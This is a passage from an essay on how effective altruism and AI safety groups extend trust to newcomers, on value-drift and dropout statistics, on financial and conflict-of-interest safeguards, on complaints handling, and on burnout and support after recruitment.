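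As treasurer, she will eventually receive a doubtful expense claim from a friend. If she queries it, the group learns that she will question a friend's claim, which no interview could have shown. It still won't know whether she can tell a good research proposal from a bad one, so the fund starts her on old applications. The fund should give her access to other people's confidential information last, because it can reverse a payment or reopen a decision but can't make her forget what she has read.

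The stages won't catch a patient opportunist, though trial tasks do catch people who are careless, impatient or dishonest out of habit. Suppose a dishonest treasurer could steal £5,000 today, or behave perfectly for two years and have a one in ten chance of a post in which he could send £500,000 to his friends. Waiting is worth £50,000 to him on average, so he waits, and his record is spotless when he applies. The fund therefore needs controls on its senior posts that are just as strict for someone with ten years of good conduct.

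Extending trust in stages also has a drawback when everyone is honest. A finance director who wants to leave a bank for AI safety will not spend a year handling only small expenses such as pizza, and an organisation that insisted on it would lose her. It can accept her record elsewhere as evidence of competence and start her as treasurer, while keeping the second signature required of every treasurer. One reader of Kuhn's essay thought the difference between 95% and 100% trust was huge, because partial trust leaves you checking details that take a lot of background to understand. That is a good argument for fully trusting an engineer's designs, but a second signature on a payment takes a minute, and an organisation would be foolish to drop it to show confidence in somebody.

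Extending trust in stages is better than the alternatives for people without contacts. An engineer from a town with no group has no friend in the field to vouch for him, but he can do a small paid task well. But he needs to know what comes next. If a group never explains how a volunteer can become treasurer, the post will go to a friend of the last treasurer.

### How many people stay

Even if an interviewer judges a newcomer's motives correctly, the person's aims or commitment may gradually change after joining, which is known as value drift. Joey Savoie made the best-known estimate of how common this is in EA in 2018. He listed 38 people he had met in his first year in EA, all of whom had considered themselves members for at least six months and had acted on it. He divided them by how large a part EA played in their lives, using donations of about 50% or 10% of income as a rough label.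 Five years later, 9 of the 16 people in the more committed group were still at that level, as were 8 of the 22 in the other group.

Savoie's figure includes anyone whose commitment had clearly fallen, although many people remember it as half of EA's members leaving within five years. He later said that about three-quarters of those who had dropped out of the 50% group had moved to the 10% group, so only about 2 of the 16 had left altogether. *More empirical data on value drift* (Todd 2020) compares Savoie's figures with several others. Benjamin Todd, then at 80,000 Hours, and his colleagues judged many of the cases themselves, partly from memory.

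| Group | People | Period | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's contacts, 50% group | 16 | 5 years | about 2, and 5 more cut back |
| Savoie's contacts, 10% group | 22 | 5 years | 14 |
| CEA's team in 2011, mostly student volunteers | 17 | 9 years | 3, and 2 more cut back |
| Everyone at a CEA weekend in 2014 | 69 | 6 years | about 10 |
| Speakers at that weekend | 24 | 6 years | 1 |
| People who had joined EA by 2014, estimated from the EA Survey | about 1,500 | 4 years | about 40% |
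| People whose career changes 80,000 Hours rated most highly | about 27 | about 2 years | 0 |

The samples are very small. If the true chance of dropping out within two years were 10%, a group of 27 would still have about a 6% chance of losing nobody. The survey estimate covers far more people, but it compares two counts instead of following individuals. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, and 885 of those who took it in 2018 said they had joined by 2014. Someone who was still involved but skipped the later survey is counted as having left, while someone who joined in 2013 but first answered in 2018 offsets a person who did leave.

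Still, the pattern is plausible. People who worked with other members or spoke at events rarely left, while those on the edges left more often. Todd guessed that about 10% of the 500 or so most committed and best-connected members would reduce their involvement over five years. His guess was 20% for the top 2,000 and 40% for people who had taken a giving pledge but were otherwise hardly involved. He expected fewer to leave in later years. By his figures, a member of the most committed group had about a 70% chance of staying for a whole career.

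Todd assumed in making these guesses that EA would continue in roughly its form at the time, and he warned that they might be too low because the movement had not yet been through a major public scandal. FTX collapsed two years later, and Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* reports that members' satisfaction then fell but was still generally positive. Nobody has repeated his exercise with the people who were involved in 2022.

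The 2024 EA Survey, which had 2,078 respondents, asked people how likely they were to still be involved in three years if EA still existed in roughly its current form. About 86% thought they probably would be, 9% gave even odds and 5% thought it unlikely. The *EA Survey 2022* had found 84% expecting to stay, so FTX's collapse doesn't seem to have changed this answer. But these surveys reach only people who are still involved. Suppose a community has 1,000 members, of whom 700 expect to stay and 300 are unsure. If 250 of the unsure members leave, the share who expect to stay will rise from 70% to 93%, even though the community has lost a quarter of its members.

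People are also poor judges of whether their commitment will last. Savoie spoke to many people whose commitment had fallen, and most had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic. He therefore advised people not to rely on their future selves. For example, someone who wants to give but hasn't chosen a charity can put the money into a donor-advised fund, so that they can't later take it back to buy a bigger house.

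EA's dropout rate doesn't look unusual beside those of other demanding commitments. Someone who spent a day comparing EA with other movements used an estimate that the average vegetarian lasts between 3.9 and 7.2 years. If the chance of giving up is the same every year, between 53% and 77% give up within five years. Megachurch youth groups seemed to lose about half of their most devoted members over the same period, according to a rough model.

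### Why people drift away

Some causes of drift are easier to deal with than others. *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift* separates value drift, where someone stops wanting to help others as much, from "lifestyle drift", where their circumstances make it harder. Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members for *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, and most did not report much change in their values. Those who did often put it down to losing touch with the community, competing values or burnout. Savoie mentioned turning points such as leaving university, moving city, marrying and having children.

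Other members can make lifestyle drift worse by mistaking it for value drift. A woman who had recently had a baby described how people in EA kept assuming that she no longer cared about having an impact and might want to stay at home. Nobody asked the baby's father, who was also a member. She pointed out that people often hear about jobs and projects by word of mouth, so those who assume that a new mother has lost interest won't tell her about them. She will then do less, which will seem to confirm their assumption.

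Most of this does not damage trust. A member who leaves to raise children or work in a bank takes no power with her. Somebody who stops caring but keeps the job is a bigger problem, and none of these figures would reveal this, since Todd counted people who still worked at EA organisations as involved. Suppose a grantmaker joined because he was worried about pandemics, but after eight years mainly wants a quiet life and his friends' approval. He would still pass any test of knowledge, and he may not have noticed the change.

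### Safeguards that work whatever the motive

An organisation can deal with the tired grantmaker without knowing his motives, by adopting rules that make it hard for anyone in his position to do much harm. The same rules help protect against swindlers and honest mistakes.

Conflict-of-interest rules are the most obvious safeguards, and the hardest for small communities to follow. If an adviser's flatmate applies for a grant, the adviser should say so and take no part in the decision. But in a field where people live, work and go to parties together, she may be the only person who knows whether the flatmate finishes things. The fund can ask her for a written account of what she has seen, tell the decision-makers about the tie, and give her no vote. If nearly everybody has a tie to the applicant, the fund should pay an outsider to read the proposal.

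A second signature helps only if the second person checks the payment. A busy co-signer who approves 30 payments at once adds no protection, so it helps to have someone check a few payments thoroughly. If a treasurer makes 40 payments a year and four are false, an auditor who picks ten at random and asks for the original invoices has about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four. Requiring a second signature also protects honest treasurers. If money goes missing, a treasurer who never released a payment alone can show that she didn't take it.

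Publishing results lets people outside the organisation do some of the checking. If a fund lists every grant with its purpose and, a year later, its outcome, a reader may notice that three grants went to people who share a house with the same adviser. But applicants may avoid bold projects if a failure will appear beside their names, and some policy work needs discretion. Published results also reveal much less about speculative research, where an honest failure and an idle year can look alike.

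Fixed terms would help with the grantmaker who has lost interest. If every adviser steps down or reapplies after three years, he can leave without embarrassment or accusation. Kuhn similarly recommends regular meetings at which leaders review many projects against their goals. Checking everyone avoids the insult of singling out one person, which would show the whole office that his manager suspects him.

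### Complaints and the community health team

People need somewhere to complain about a mentor who shouts at his fellows or pesters them for dates, because accounts and audits don't reveal that behaviour. The main place in EA is CEA's community health team, which takes reports of harassment and other bad behaviour. It can keep people out of CEA's conferences, advise the organisers of local groups and warn others about a risk. It can't sack someone from an organisation that CEA doesn't run, or make a witness talk.

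The team's critics have worried most about complaints against people close to it. In February 2023 a trustee of Effective Ventures, then CEA's parent charity, resigned after apologising for his behaviour towards a woman in the community. A member of the team had known about the complaint since 2021, and critics asked why the trustee had stayed on the board. The team may have had reasons it couldn't share, such as the wishes of the person who complained. But a team inside CEA will struggle to look independent when a complaint is about CEA's leaders, trustees or funders, and it would do better to hand those cases to an outside investigator.

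Another difficulty is that people may not complain unless the team keeps complaints secret, but this secrecy prevents members from judging whether the team is too lenient or too harsh. The team could reduce this problem by regularly publishing, without names, how many complaints it received, how long they took to handle and what it did, and by letting anyone it bans appeal to somebody outside the team.

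People in AI safety with no background in EA may not know the team exists, and they can be more vulnerable than a student in a local group. A research fellow's mentor may also be her main reference, a friend of the people who will read her next application, and a guest at her housemates' parties. If the programme pays for her room, a quarrel with him could also put her housing at risk. If he asks her to work through the weekend on a paper that will carry his name, she would risk the next two years of her career by refusing. Programmes can reduce his power over her by having a second person supervise her work closely enough to write a reference, forbidding mentors to date their fellows, and promising that a fellow who complains will keep her stipend and housing.

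### Burnout after entry

In 2026 an organiser who had spent the summer on the generalists' residency at Constellation, and had seen a fair amount of burnout there, asked whether the field thinks enough about people after recruiting them. One resident had arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in AI safety, but quickly burned out and moved back towards a more conventional career. The cause seemed to be more than overwork. The resident already found it hard to keep work and life apart, and people talked about AI at lunch, at home with their housemates and at evening events.

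Other residents were surprised by ordinary failings in the more senior people they worked with, such as unclear expectations and dropped tasks. The organiser suspected that a field where everything seems urgent rewards people who are good in emergencies and neglects those who are reliable day to day. These observations come from a single summer in one intense setting, and the organiser admitted that other high-pressure fields may have the same problems.

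Some survey results support this. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from 2026, describes a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (Julian Hazell, 2026) reports that 68% of them had difficulty switching off from work, 60% had impostor syndrome (the feeling of being a fraud) and 59% had experienced burnout. Just over half said such problems had at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder. Most were managing but found it hard to rest and stay motivated.

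These percentages are probably too high for the field as a whole. Clearer Thinking, Greenberg's organisation, appears to have recruited respondents through an open invitation to a survey about psychological challenges, which people who have had such challenges are more likely to accept. It also invited people who no longer do this kind of work. The EA Survey rarely reaches them, so it probably understates such problems. In 2024, 14% of its respondents said that EA had made their mental health worse and 37% said it had made it better. Among highly engaged members, 18% said worse and 40% said better.

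Hazell asked an AI model to estimate how much work the field loses to these problems, and the estimate was 6 to 7%. He had only skimmed the model's reasoning, and he thought the real loss was larger. At 6 to 7%, a field of 1,100 full-time workers would be losing the work of about 70 people.

### Stakes or short contracts?

Hazell's readers disagreed about the cause. One doubted that the fear of catastrophe was special, and compared the results with figures a chatbot had collected from studies of young academics. In those studies, 42% of the academics often felt like impostors and 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The questions differed, so a gap of ten points doesn't mean much, but the two groups look broadly alike. The commenter thought AI safety might simply have copied a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain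 careers.

Another commenter objected that universities offer bad pay and little security while AI safety has plenty of money, so if the stress is similar, the work itself must be adding to it. The first commenter answered that much of the field is insecure too. Of 647 people who had completed at least one of nine AI safety fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one. MATS followed one group of 18 fellows for five months after an extension of their fellowship. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for doctorates, three had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed.

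The first commenter is more convincing about the fellows, who may have to reapply for funding every few months. A funder could test the idea by giving half of a group of similar fellows two-year grants and the other half the usual short ones, then comparing how well they sleep and how many stay. Longer contracts won't help people with secure jobs who lie awake thinking about the end of the world. Hazell's suggestions fit them better. He wants a list of therapists who understand the field, more support groups, and less admiration for people who never stop working.

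The main obstacle may be reaching people rather than a shortage of support services. One coach who had been in EA for ten years had received only about a dozen enquiries from the community outside conferences, and a directory of mental health providers for EA members already lists 80. Rethink Wellbeing, a charity that runs free support groups, also says it has difficulty reaching people. Newcomers might use such services more if employers introduced them in the first week and let people attend during working hours.

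### What newcomers need

Honest information about jobs should come first. Before applicants resign from their current jobs, a fellowship can tell them how many of its last 50 graduates have permanent posts, how many are on another short grant and how many have left the field. A mid-career lawyer needs this more than a student does, because she may have a partner with a job, children at school and colleagues who respect her. Persuading her that AI risk matters is no use if no organisation has a post for a lawyer.

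A newcomer also needs a mentor, but the people best able to help are hard to find. ElliotTep noted, in reply to Besceli, that the circles where veterans meet aren't open to everyone, so public events end up serving newer people. Nobody planned this, and veterans can hardly be blamed for having dinner with friends after a day of work on AI safety. But a newcomer could attend every public event for a year and hear about jobs only after someone's friend had taken them.

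Organisers could ask veterans for a smaller commitment than regular attendance, such as two hours a month. If 100 veterans agreed, 200 newcomers could each have an hour with an experienced member every month. Organisers should match people by the help they need rather than by who already knows whom. A newcomer can also safely tell a mentor that she is unhappy if the mentor has no say over her job or grants.

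Newcomers also need people outside the field. A colleague of the organiser at Constellation was bothered by how much he had picked up the gestures and speech rhythms of people around him in AI safety. The organiser thought that people who knew someone before they entered the field might notice changes that newer friends miss, and planned to interview AI safety workers and, where possible, their relatives and old friends. A father may believe that AI is dangerous and still think his daughter is wrong to drop out of university. He may be mistaken, but he knew her before she joined, and his job doesn't depend on the field.

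While funders count only new arrivals, recruiters have little reason to spend time supporting people after they join. Thirty recruits who each stay for one year provide 30 years of work, while ten who each stay for five provide 50 and need a third as many places on introductory courses. A funder that asked every programme how its graduates were doing after three years, including those who had left, would give recruiters a reason to care about how long people stay.
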